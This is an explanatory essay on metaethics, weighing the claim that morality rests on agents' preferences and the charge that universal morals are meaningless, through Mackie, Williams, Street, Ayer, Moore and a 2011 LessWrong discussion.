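# Ethics as the preferences of agents, and the charge that universal morals are meaningless

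## What does it mean to say that ethics is a matter of preferences?

The preference view is that what is right or good depends on what some agent or agents prefer. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, which in most of this literature means a person. To prefer one outcome to another is to favour it for any reason, including appetite, affection, habit or principle. People who hold the view disagree about whose preferences count. Some also make a much stronger claim, that it is meaningless to talk of morals that bind every agent regardless of what the agent wants. Their most direct opponents are moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers, feels or believes.

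Both claims appear in comments from April and May 2011 on Luke Muehlhauser's *What is Metaethics?* (2011), a short survey of the field posted on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning. A commenter writing as NMJablonski started from a simple picture of the world as containing intelligent agents trying to fulfil their preferences. When people called an action "right", they might mean that they preferred it, that most agents in some place preferred it, or that it scored well on some arbitrary measure. NMJablonski could make sense of all these uses, but not of "right" used apart from any agent's preferences. NMJablonski could not see what the word then referred to, and thought it perhaps had no meaning.

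That right and wrong derive from preferences and that universal morals are meaningless are separate claims. Someone can accept the first and still think that what moral realists say is intelligible but false, so the second needs its own argument.

The idea that good and evil depend on what people want is much older than the forum. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that whatever a man desires is what "he for his part calleth Good", and that nothing is "simply and absolutely so". David Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, held that people become aware of moral good and evil by feeling approval or disapproval from an unbiased point of view, and that they cannot do so by reason alone. Edward Westermarck, a social scientist, used anthropology in works of 1906–8 and 1932 to argue that morals differ deeply between peoples and that the truth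 of a moral judgment is relative. Hume's unbiased approval is a much more demanding standard than Hobbes's desire, and the difference matters when deciding which preferences count.

### Ethics and metaethics

The preference view is a thesis in metaethics, and much confusion about it comes from reading it as a thesis in ethics. In Muehlhauser's division, applied ethics covers questions such as whether abortion is right or when lying is acceptable. Normative ethics covers the principles behind such answers, which might be the greatest good of the greatest number, a list of unbreakable rules, or a social contract. Metaethics covers what moral language means, whether there are moral facts, and how anyone could know them. Mark Schroeder, in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015), reports the common comparison that metaethics relates to normative ethics roughly as philosophy of science relates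 to science.

People can agree at one level of ethics and disagree at another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives the example of two utilitarians who disagree about physician-assisted suicide. Two people could also disagree about utilitarianism but share a view of what moral claims are. So a person who holds the preference view may condemn stealing as firmly as any realist does, while disagreeing with the realist about what that condemnation means.

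Anthropologists study what people think is right. They could describe those beliefs and customs completely without telling us what is right. Someone who holds the preference view thinks that facts about people's attitudes help to settle what is right, but that is a philosophical claim, and no survey of customs establishes it.

### Five accounts of one sentence

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce compares the main positions through their accounts of one sentence, "stealing is wrong".

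| Position | What a speaker does in saying "stealing is wrong" | Can the sentence be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | States a fact about stealing that holds whatever anyone prefers, feels or believes | Yes |
| Non-objectivism | States a fact about stealing that depends on somebody's attitudes | Yes, if the attitudes are the right ones |
| Subjectivism (one kind of non-objectivism) | Reports the speaker's own attitude: "I disapprove of stealing" | Yes, whenever the speaker does disapprove |
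| Non-cognitivism | Expresses an attitude or gives a command: "Don't steal!" | No; it is neither true nor false |
| Error theory | Tries to state a fact, that stealing has the property of being wrong | No; nothing has that property |

Non-objectivism, the least familiar of these, is the view that moral facts are like the price of a diamond, to use Joyce's example. The diamond would consist of carbon even if everyone thought otherwise, but its price of $1000 would change if everyone came to value it differently. The price is still a fact, which people can know and an individual buyer can get wrong.

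Error theorists view moral claims much as atheists view religious ones. They think people who make moral claims are making real assertions, but that the world lacks what would make those assertions true. An error theorist therefore denies that stealing is wrong, but also denies that it is permissible, since permissibility is also a moral property and nothing has moral properties.

The preference view is a form of non-objectivism if its holder thinks moral sentences state facts. NMJablonski's first reading of "right", the actions that the speaker prefers, is subjectivism in the table's narrow sense. The second, the actions that most agents in a place prefer, is non-objectivism about a group. The third, the arbitrary measure, fits non-objectivism only if some agent cares about the measure.

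The charge of meaninglessness is closest to an unusual variety of error theory that Joyce mentions. On this view, speakers mean to assert something when they use moral sentences, but they fail because moral concepts are too confused or ill-defined for those sentences to be true or false. NMJablonski's version of the charge is narrower, because it exempts every moral sentence that someone can tie to a preference.

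Philosophers define moral realism differently. According to Geoff Sayre-McCord's *Moral realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Some philosophers also require the facts to be independent of human thought and practice. Without that requirement, a non-objectivist, who thinks the facts do depend on human thought or practice, counts as a realist. The dispute about preferences concerns "robust" realism, which requires this independence.

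"Depends on" is also vague. Suppose that goodness depends on the attitudes of one person, Mary. Joyce lists three things this could mean: a thing is good if and only if Mary approves of it, if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or if and only if it merits her approval. The first two are recognisable preference views. The third is doubtful as one, because a thing might merit approval that Mary never gives and never would give, and its goodness would then depend on something other than her attitudes.

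### Egoism, relativism and preference utilitarianism

A preference can be about anything, including somebody else's good, so the view that right is what agents prefer is not a defence of selfishness. It implies neither psychological egoism, the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare, nor ethical egoism, the claim that an act is right if and only if it maximises the agent's self-interest.

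Joshua May, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, attributes the mistaken step from preference to self-interest to two confusions, in an argument that goes back to Joseph Butler's sermons of 1726. The first starts from the truism that people act on their own desires and concludes that those desires must be for their own benefit, but a person can desire something that isn't for their own benefit. The second confuses the satisfaction of a desire, which happens when the thing wanted comes about, with the satisfaction a person feels when pleased. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that a chimpanzees' tea party take place in the cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will. He prefers that the party take place even though he will be dead and get no pleasure from it, and he does not want it for anyone else's benefit.

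Egoism does follow if self-interest is defined as the satisfaction of any desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that the more plausible desire accounts of self-interest restrict which desires count. Without such a restriction, a parent who starves to feed a child acts from self-interest by definition, and egoism is no longer a claim about how people behave.

Relativism needs more careful treatment, because many people who hold the preference view are also relativists. Chris Gowans, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), distinguishes a descriptive thesis, that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals, from a metaethical one, that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group. On the metaethical thesis, "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. The standard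 may also be an individual's, either that of the person judging or that of the person being judged. If a thief sees nothing wrong with his stealing and a neighbour disapproves, the judgment that the stealing is wrong is true by the neighbour's standard and false by the thief's.

None of this settles whether moral facts depend on attitudes. As Joyce points out, the opposite of relativism is absolutism, the position that moral claims can be true without being relative to anyone. Someone who believes that each social caste has its own duties, simply because that is how the universe is, is both a relativist and a realist. Roderick Firth (1952), by contrast, identified moral properties with the tendency to draw certain responses from an "ideal observer", who is all-knowing, disinterested and dispassionate. His account ties right and wrong to attitudes, though only hypothetical ones, and makes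 them the same for everybody. A preference view is relativist only if it adds that different agents' preferences yield different verdicts and that no further standard decides between them. NMJablonski's version seems to be relativist in this way.

The view that ethics is a matter of preferences differs from preference utilitarianism, a normative theory on which the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. A preference utilitarian can be a moral realist who believes everyone has this duty, including people who would prefer to ignore it. Elizabeth Tropman (2018) has proposed a test on which ordinary utilitarianism counts as objective. In Joyce's summary, a moral fact about an act fails to be objective only if it depends solely on someone's attitude to the act or someone's belief or attitude about its moral status. Utilitarian rightness passes because it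 depends not only on people's happiness but also on how the act compares with the alternatives. The same reasoning applies if preferences replace happiness. Also, unlike preference utilitarianism, the preference view by itself doesn't require anyone to add up preferences. An agent who cares only about three friends has no reason, relative to that agent's own preferences, to count anyone else.

### Four things "universal" can mean

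Disputes over "universal morals" are often about different things, because the phrase has at least four senses. The preference view conflicts with only some of them.

A rule is universal in scope if it applies to everyone, as "Nobody may steal" does. The preference view allows such rules, because one person can have a preference about how everyone acts, such as that nobody steal. Firth's ideal observer also supplies a single standard for all. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed a moral code that would strike a fair bargain among all agents, under which no agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Such a code could apply to every agent and still rest entirely on their preferences.

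Universal acceptance is a fact about what people believe, and most discussion of moral diversity concerns only this sense of universality. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. Only empirical work can show how much cultures differ, and Gowans notes that the extent is disputed. The claim that nobody could show one set of values to be better is philosophical, and it would need defending even if all cultures agreed. If everyone accepted a rule against stealing, a defender of the preference view could still attribute this to shared preferences.

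The sense of "universal" that causes the most trouble is rational force, meaning that a rule would move any agent who reasoned correctly, whatever that agent already cared about. Hume, in the third book of his *Treatise*, described opponents who believed in standards of right and wrong that are the same for every rational being and bind even God. Defenders of the preference view usually side with Hume. Gilbert Harman, a modern relativist, argues in Gowans's summary that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have motivating reasons to do it. Being rational does not supply such reasons, on his account, because they depend on particular desires or intentions, which a person may lack. The premise about motivation is controversial, and many philosophers think a moral judgment can apply to someone whom it does not motivate.

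Some preference views, however, leave room for rational force. Suppose that what is right for a person depends on what that person would want with full information and after clear reflection. If all agents would want the same thing under those conditions, then one rule would move every fully rational agent and still depend on what agents want. Whether they would converge is a hard, open question.

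Last, a rule may be independent of attitudes, meaning that it holds whatever anyone prefers, feels or believes. Robust realists claim that moral rules are like this, which the preference view rules out by definition. Independence from attitudes differs from rational force, since a realist can hold that cruelty is wrong in itself and also that a clear-headed villain might know this and be entirely unmoved. John Mackie, who gave error theory its name in 1977, thought that morality would then have lost its authority. If wrongness gives the villain no reason to stop, the villain can admit to doing wrong and not care. So Mackie took moral claims to imply categorical reasons, which an agent has whatever the agent wants. He found nothing in the world that could supply such reasons, and concluded that moral claims are untrue. A defender of the preference view can agree with Mackie that there are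 no such reasons and still call stealing wrong, using "wrong" to say something about what agents prefer.

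## What are the arguments for grounding ethics in preferences?

The case for the preference view rests mostly on four arguments, about motivation, economy, evolution and the variety of possible minds. For each, we need to ask whether it works, and whether it supports the preference view or only counts against moral realism, which error theorists and non-cognitivists also reject.

### Motivation

Hume argued in the *Treatise* that reason alone does not make people aware of good and evil, because moral convictions make people act and reason cannot do this by itself. A walker can work out by reasoning that a mushroom is poisonous, but this stops her from eating it only if she wants to stay well. Non-cognitivists can use this argument as easily as people who think moral claims report facts about preferences.

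Bernard Williams developed a more exact argument from the same idea. Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons*, was writing about reasons for action in general, so his argument needs an extra premise to reach morality:

1. If a person morally ought to do something, that person has a reason to do it.
2. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what the person already cares about, could lead the person to want to do it.
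3. So a person morally ought to do something only if such deliberation could lead the person to want to do it.

Williams defended only the claim about reasons. He declined to assume that "there is a reason to" and "ought to" are equivalent. Philosophers such as Mackie and Harman linked the two because they thought that a moral demand must give the person a reason to comply.

Williams counted loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, as well as desires, among the things a person "already cares about". But he held that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it rests on a false belief. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, and they can have reasons they don't know about.

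Deliberation also involves more than finding means to ends. A person may work out how to satisfy two wants in one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Someone who imagines an outcome vividly may stop wanting it. So the view already relies on something like idealised preference, meaning what an agent would prefer under better conditions.

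Williams tested the claim on Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Learning this would not change his family's mind, because they mean that he has an "external" reason, one that does not depend on his motives.

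Williams objected that people must sometimes be able to act on a reason, and that when they do, the reason must help explain their action. The supposed reason could not by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since it was just as true when he had no wish to enlist. His coming to believe that family honour is a reason might explain it. But a man who believes that has some disposition to act for family honour, so he has a reason in Williams's own, internal sense.

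The family's defender therefore has to explain how Owen could reach that belief by deliberating correctly, whatever he cared about before. Persuading him with a stirring speech would not be enough. If the new motive follows rationally from his old ones, he already had an internal reason, and if it doesn't, he had nothing to deliberate from. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way to say something else, and he called the suggestion that Owen is being irrational "bluff".

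Realists can reply that a person may have a reason he fails to appreciate. A landlord might feel nothing about his tenants' freezing, however long he deliberated. A realist will say that the cold is still a reason for him to mend the boiler, and that his indifference is a defect in him. People often come to appreciate things through upbringing, long exposure or conversion, and someone who learns to appreciate music in this way may well think it was worth hearing before. Williams excludes such cases from the start by requiring that the new motive come from deliberation on old ones. But he also admitted that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, which seems to make the exclusion harder to defend.

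The realist still has to explain why the landlord's change of heart would be a correction and not merely a change. Williams was willing to call such a person cruel or selfish, but he denied that the landlord must be failing to respond to a reason. That is a much smaller disagreement than one about whether anyone may criticise the landlord.

A harder case for Williams involves a person's own future. In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses Derek Parfit's example of a person who is indifferent to whatever happens on future Tuesdays. This person would choose terrible agony every Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday, knowing that the agony will be unbearable. The person has made no factual mistake. If no deliberation would change the choice, then on Williams's account the person has no reason to choose the pinprick, which is very hard to believe.

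A defender could count the desires the person will have on Tuesday, but would then need to explain why they matter on Monday. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and infers moral realism from the existence of irrational desires. That inference is too quick, because even if I had a reason to avoid my own agony whatever I now want, it would not follow that I had a reason to care about yours.

### Economy and strangeness

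Mackie's "argument from queerness" (he used the word to mean strangeness) appeared in his *Ethics* in 1977. Selim Berker's lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) compares it with the case against phlogiston, a substance that all flammable bodies would have to store and then release as they burned. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. On the standard reading, Mackie's argument has the same form:

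1. If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive, which means that they would tell people what to do, and move those who knew of them, whatever those people happened to want.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So moral values do not exist.

Mackie gave two reasons for thinking that no values are objectively prescriptive. The first is that such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". He illustrated this with Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who knows the Form pursues it, because "to-be-pursuedness" is somehow built into it. The second is that people would need a special faculty to detect such values, unlike any of the ordinary ways they find things out.

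A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds a puzzle for moral realists about how moral facts relate to ordinary ones. An act may be wrong because it causes terrible pain. The connection between the pain and the wrongness doesn't follow from logic or from the meanings of the words, but it isn't a coincidence either, so realists have to explain what kind of connection it is.

*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, also by Berker, disputes the standard reading. It argues that Mackie denied only that values are objective and was not a moral nihilist of any kind.

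On the standard reading, Mackie's argument is as bad for preferences as for realism. Facts about what people prefer are not objectively prescriptive. If moral values have to be, preferences cannot supply them. So a defender of the preference view has to agree with Mackie about the world and disagree with him about what morality requires:

1. Nothing directs every agent regardless of what the agent wants.
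2. An act can be right or wrong without anything of that kind.
3. Preferences exist, and people already use them to explain what agents do.
4. So facts about preferences are the most economical candidates for moral facts.

This argument is appealing because it doesn't require us to believe in anything new. We already rely on preferences when we predict that a neighbour will take the earlier train because she hates being late, and economists rely on them when they study what people buy. It is also clear how preferences could move people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who think practical demands arise from desires, emotions or institutions can explain those demands more easily than realists can.

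But theories that don't ground ethics in preferences can be just as economical. Naturalist realists believe that moral facts are ordinary, scientific facts. A utilitarian of this sort may identify moral obligation with producing happiness, which is no stranger than preference. Other naturalists compare goodness to water, which was H₂O long before anyone knew it. Goodness might likewise be a natural property that nobody has yet specified.

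Defenders of the preference view usually answer with Mackie's point about the villain, that such facts would have no authority over a person who doesn't care about the general happiness. This answer works only for versions of the view that base ethics on the agent's own preferences. If wrongness depends on what most people in a town prefer, it has no more authority over a resident with different preferences than those facts have over the villain.

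A different reply to Mackie compares morality with the norms of belief. Suppose an engineer reads strong evidence that a bridge is unsafe. It seems she ought to believe this, even if she would much rather not. If so, there are demands on belief that hold whatever the believer wants, and they look as strange as moral demands. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument because it defends morality by showing that the same objection applies to other things we don't want to reject. The MIT handout lists number, identity, necessity and causation among other possible companions.

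A defender of the preference view could accept the comparison and say that norms of belief also depend on aims, such as wanting to know the truth. Critics consider this self-defeating because it implies that someone with no interest in truth has no reason to believe Mackie's conclusion. That may be so, but his premises would be no less true, and an argument can be sound even if nobody is obliged to believe it.

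The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone can make reasons for action depend on an agent's ends without obviously having to do the same for reasons for belief. One way to separate the two is to distinguish evidence from obligation. A shadow on a patient's lung scan makes a tumour more likely, whatever he wants to know, but his wishes may affect whether he ought to think about it.

This only weakens the comparison. If the patient studies the scan, understands it and concludes that he is healthy, most people will think he has made a mistake that does not depend on his wishes. Anyone who argues against moral demands on the grounds that they are strange needs to explain that mistake.

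### Origins

Mackie's argument leaves realists free to insist that the world contains some strange things. An argument about evolution puts a different pressure on them, by asking how human beings could have come to know the moral facts. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aimed her argument at realism about value of every kind, moral value included. The attitudes from which realists take value to be independent include, in her usage, desires, feelings of approval, and considered judgments about what is good. Her argument runs as follows:

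1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. If truths about value are independent of our attitudes, then either natural selection had no relation to those truths, or it favoured ancestors who could grasp them.
3. If there was no relation, most of our judgments about value are probably mistaken.
4. The idea that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp such truths is bad science.
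5. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution relates to value.

Street cites judgments that recur across times and cultures as evidence of natural selection's influence. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. The opposite judgments are conceivable, but a creature that took danger to its life as a reason for doing something would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

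In Street's account, people inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, not moral beliefs, and considered judgments later grew out of these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and human morality would have looked very different. Street presented this account as conditional. She was sceptical about the details of her evolutionary story and relied only on its outline.

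One option for a realist is to deny that natural selection had any relation to moral truth. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tide steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection for reproductive success had pushed people toward the true ones.

The realist may say that reflection can correct for natural selection's influence on our values. Street's answer was that people can assess a value only by relying on other values. They test their judgment about lying, for example, against their judgments about trust and harm, which selection also influenced. If selection distorted all of these judgments, checking them against one another won't remove the distortion.

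The alternative is that selection helped people to recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street called this the tracking account and treated it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with another, the "adaptive link" account. On the second account, valuing one's children was useful because it made people look after them, whether or not the judgment was true, just as a reflex is useful because it pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

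Street thought the rival hypothesis was easily the better one because it does without independent moral truths and explains the mechanism more clearly. An animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, but it is not obvious how grasping an independent truth about value would help an animal, since it can't physically run into one. Many truths are useless to an animal, such as whether electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies are present, and a faculty for detecting them would waste energy.

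The rival explanation also accounts for more. People have a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if the tendency directed help toward relatives and likely cooperators. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment can hardly explain the tendency by saying that it tracked the truth.

The preference view does not have to explain why attitudes shaped by natural selection would match independent moral truths, because it holds that those attitudes determine what is valuable. Street argued that naturalist realists still face this problem. Evolution could easily have equipped people to detect natural facts, such as what causes pain, but the naturalist must still decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and will rely on the same evolved judgments to do it.

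Some realists answer that evolution could have led people to moral truths without aiming at them. Suppose survival is good, whatever anyone thinks. Creatures that value their survival tend to survive, so selection produces creatures that value it, and their belief that survival is good is true. Selection would then explain why their belief matches the moral truth.

An obvious objection is that this argument assumes a moral truth to show that people can know moral truths. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, responded that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. He concluded that, either way, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

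This has some merit, because nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without at some point trusting their eyes. But the parallel is imperfect. Biology explains why accurate eyesight helped animals survive, whereas the realist's explanation works only for someone who already grants that survival is good, so it can't help a person who doubts all evolved values. Street's argument therefore leaves realists taking at least one claim about value on trust, though it does not refute realism.

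Other realists have defended the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argued that the three main objections to it fail. Bentham's Bulldog, following the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, offers a more limited defence, arguing that evolution should have made people good judges of their own experiences, and that on reflection they find that pain is bad. The claim about evolution is plausible. But people can tell by introspection only that pain hurts and that they want it to stop, which someone who grounds value in preferences can accept. Introspection seems the wrong way to check the further claim that pain would be bad whatever anyone's attitude to it.

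Evolution also creates some trouble for the preference view. If attitudes determine what is valuable, then hostility to outsiders counts too, and it has the same evolutionary origin as love of one's children. A defender who wants to discount it has to say that people would give it up on reflection, or that it conflicts with other things they care about more. Either answer makes what is valuable depend on idealised preferences rather than the ones people evolved to have.

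### The variety of possible minds

The argument that circulates most on LessWrong is about persuasion. Its usual source is an essay of 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, though the full argument goes beyond anything he claimed:

1. For every moral argument, there could be a mind that the argument would not persuade.
2. If a moral claim were true independently of preferences, some argument for it would persuade every possible mind.
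3. So no moral claim is true independently of preferences.

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that no argument could persuade every possible mind. The first is the number of possible minds. If we count only those that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, a statement about all of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false. The second is physical. Suppose that a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. Somebody could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. He would do this however good the argument was, so whether an argument compels assent depends on the mind that hears it.

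This argument is convincing, but it applies to every subject. Yudkowsky's own example is a barrel of red and white balls. After drawing four red balls and one white, a mind that uses Laplace's rule of succession gives the next ball a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, of being red. Another mind that follows the rules of probability but started with different beliefs about the barrel gives it 2/7. There may be no argument that would bring the two to agree, even though what is in the barrel doesn't depend on what either believes.

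Modus ponens is the rule that lets a reasoner go from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". In Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts the premises of such an inference but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if those premises are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, and Achilles can go on adding premises forever. In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky points out that a mind needs the habit of drawing the conclusion, and that no list of beliefs can substitute for it. Argument therefore cannot persuade something that lacks the habit, such as a rock.

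Nobody concludes from the Tortoise's stubbornness that modus ponens is invalid. So failing to persuade an agent does not show that there is no truth to persuade it of, and the second premise of the argument is false. Yudkowsky similarly warned that validity, worth and even objectivity cannot rest on an argument that would convince every physically possible mind.

A better version of the argument sets aside minds that cannot reason. A mind that rejects modus ponens will get into trouble. It may know that it will drown if the ice is thin, know that the ice is thin, and still walk onto it. An agent with monstrous goals need not have this problem. If it reasons perfectly, learns every ordinary fact and still doesn't care about cruelty, it looks more like someone with different preferences than like the Tortoise.

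The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goals, except those that are too complex for the agent to use or that refer to its own intelligence. By intelligence he meant effectiveness at achieving goals in varied situations.

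Armstrong's main argument was that anyone who denies the thesis must accept some very strong claims. If an intelligent agent could not have a certain goal, then a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve that goal could not do so, and a million years of well-funded effort could not produce an efficient machine that pursued it. This is hard to believe given what people have wanted and achieved so far. Armstrong thought the case was strong for agents that could exist in principle, but he did not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build.

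If Armstrong is right, that is a problem for realists who expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to become moral, and he cited several writers who hold such views. It is little problem for other realists. An agent that is very good at getting what it wants might still be unaware of a moral truth, because Armstrong's definition of intelligence does not require moral knowledge. Or it might know that cruelty is wrong and not care. Armstrong chose not to argue about moral realism, and his thesis leaves open whether it is true.

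### Which of these arguments favour preferences?

The argument from possible minds counts against the idea that moral truths would move every intelligent agent. Realists can give up that idea, and the argument does not by itself support grounding ethics in preferences. Mackie's argument, if it works, rules out realism but leaves error theory as the default view. Someone who wants to ground ethics in preferences must then show that an act can be wrong without being objectively prescriptive, which is a question about what moral claims mean.

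Street's argument gives more support to grounding ethics in preferences, because it favours positions on which value depends on attitudes over those on which it doesn't. But error theorists and non-cognitivists have no independent moral truths to explain either. Her "attitudes" also include both desires and judgments about what is good, so an account could be consistent with her argument without giving preferences a special role.

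Williams comes closest to a positive argument, since he ties an agent's reasons to what that agent cares about. His argument therefore suits only some versions of the preference view. On Williams's account, Owen Wingrave has no reason to do what his family, his society or an ideal observer would prefer, unless something he already cares about gives him one.

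## Is talk of universal morals meaningless?

Williams said that claims about external reasons were false, incoherent or a misleading way to say something else. A false claim such as "There is a post office on the moon" still makes sense, because we know what would make it true. "The number seven is asleep" is harder to call false, because it is unclear what it would mean for a number to sleep. People who call universal morals meaningless think that "Cruelty is wrong, whatever anyone prefers" is more like the sentence about the number.

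They have had at least five different reasons for thinking so:

- No possible observation bears on the claim.
- Nobody can define its moral words without using other moral words.
- The words made sense only while people believed in a divine lawgiver.
- Nobody can understand the idea of a categorical reason, which a person has whatever that person wants.
- Ordinary moral talk is too inconsistent to be about anything.

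An answer to one of these is often no answer to the others.

### Claims that no observation could test

The complaint about observation comes from logical positivism, a movement that began in Vienna. Its leading English representative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, was A. J. Ayer, who was 24 when he wrote his book about it. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), argued roughly as follows:

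1. Unless a sentence is true by definition, it states a fact only if some possible experience is relevant to whether it is true.
2. "Stealing is wrong" is not true by definition, and it does not mean the same as any sentence about people's feelings, desires or happiness, which experience could test.
3. If it is about something else, no experience is relevant to it, because there is no test that would decide between people whose moral intuitions conflict.
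4. So "stealing is wrong" does not state a fact.

Ayer thought that saying "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" was like saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. The tone adds no information, but it shows how the speaker feels and may influence what the thief does next. On this view, called non-cognitivism, moral talk is "meaningless" only in the sense that moral words add nothing to the facts a sentence states.

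The second premise is a problem for anyone who uses Ayer's conclusion to support the preference view. NMJablonski found "right" intelligible when it meant what some agent prefers. Ayer denied that it ordinarily means this, because someone can say without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong, or that people desire some bad things. Ayer allowed that "wrong" may simply report that a particular society finds an act repugnant, but he counted such sentences as sociology.

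The first premise is the weak point. No experience seems relevant to whether it is true, and it isn't true by definition in any ordinary sense of "fact", so it states no fact by its own standard. Ayer replied in the introduction to the 1946 edition that he meant the principle as a definition. But nobody has to accept his definition, and a realist can say that moral claims have meaning in the ordinary sense even if they lack it in Ayer's.

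Ayer began his chapter on ethics by treating value judgments as an objection to his verification principle, and he admitted that an "absolutist" theory of ethics would undermine his whole case. If we are more confident that "cruelty is wrong" is meaningful than that the principle is true, we should give up the principle.

The principle is also too weak to rule out moral claims. *Logical Positivism* explains that Ayer rejected the demand that experience settle a question conclusively, and required only that some possible experience be relevant. But many scientific claims yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions, and moral claims can yield predictions in the same way. If slavery is unjust and people tend to rebel against injustice, we should expect slaves to rebel. A positivist will say that the slaves' misery predicts the rebellion just as well, so the injustice explains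 nothing. Even if that is right, it is a reason to doubt that there are moral facts, not that sentences about them have content.

### Words that nobody can define

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, NMJablonski and another commenter, Amanojack, complained that moral terms lacked a clear definition. People on the forum often test a disputed word by asking one another to make the same point without it. The two sceptics wanted moral realists to do this with "moral" and "should". Dictionary definitions did not help, because they were circular. A dictionary may define "moral" by "right", "right" by "ought", and "ought" by "moral duty".

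The commenter Peterdjones replied that people have to understand the word "soul" to deny that souls exist. Error theory depends on the same point, because moral sentences cannot be false unless they mean something. McPherson and Plunkett (2025) note in *After Metaethics* that the word "phlogiston" is about something even though phlogiston does not exist.

Peterdjones's reply works against anyone who says both that universal morals are meaningless and that they don't exist. It works less well against someone who only says they don't understand the idea, as NMJablonski mostly did. People can also say a lot about what a soul would be, for example that it thinks and could outlive the body. The sceptics wanted a similar description of universal morals.

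Another participant, Eugine_Nier, compared their request to asking someone to define physics without using the word "reality". Definitions have to stop somewhere. Geometers can leave "point" undefined, as set theorists can with "set", and nobody accuses them of talking nonsense.

A sceptic can answer that geometers have axioms about points and physicists have instruments, so their undefined words still have a definite use. Rules also constrain the use of moral words, though less tightly. If two acts and their circumstances are exactly alike, anyone who calls only one of the acts wrong has misunderstood "wrong". So has anyone who thinks that wrongness is no grounds for criticism. But these rules do very little to settle which acts are wrong, and people with completely different morals can follow all of them.

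The test also creates a problem for preferences, because it is not easy to explain "prefer" without "want", "favour", "value" or "choose". Elsewhere in the discussion, a participant asked whose preferences were at issue in "It is morally wrong for Alice to lie to Bob": Alice's, Bob's, the speaker's or everybody's. A commenter who wanted to do without moral philosophy answered that the speaker objects to the lie and is trying to influence Alice by appealing to a higher authority. But the appeal can influence Alice only if she understands it. If "wrong" meant nothing to her beyond the speaker's dislike, she could say that she didn't care what the speaker disliked.

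The best-known argument that moral words have no definition is much older. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" stands for a simple property, which nobody can analyse into parts, just as nobody can define "yellow" for a person who has never seen it. Philosophers call his main argument the open question argument. Applied to preferences, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "what I prefer".
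2. Then "I prefer this, but is it good?" would be like "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Anyone who understood the words would know the answer.
3. But a person can understand all the words in "I prefer this, but is it good?" and not know the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "what I prefer".

The same argument seems to work against "pleasant", "approved of by most people" and any other proposed definition. Ayer's point about the man who approves of what is wrong is closely related, although Ayer concluded that "good" stands for no property.

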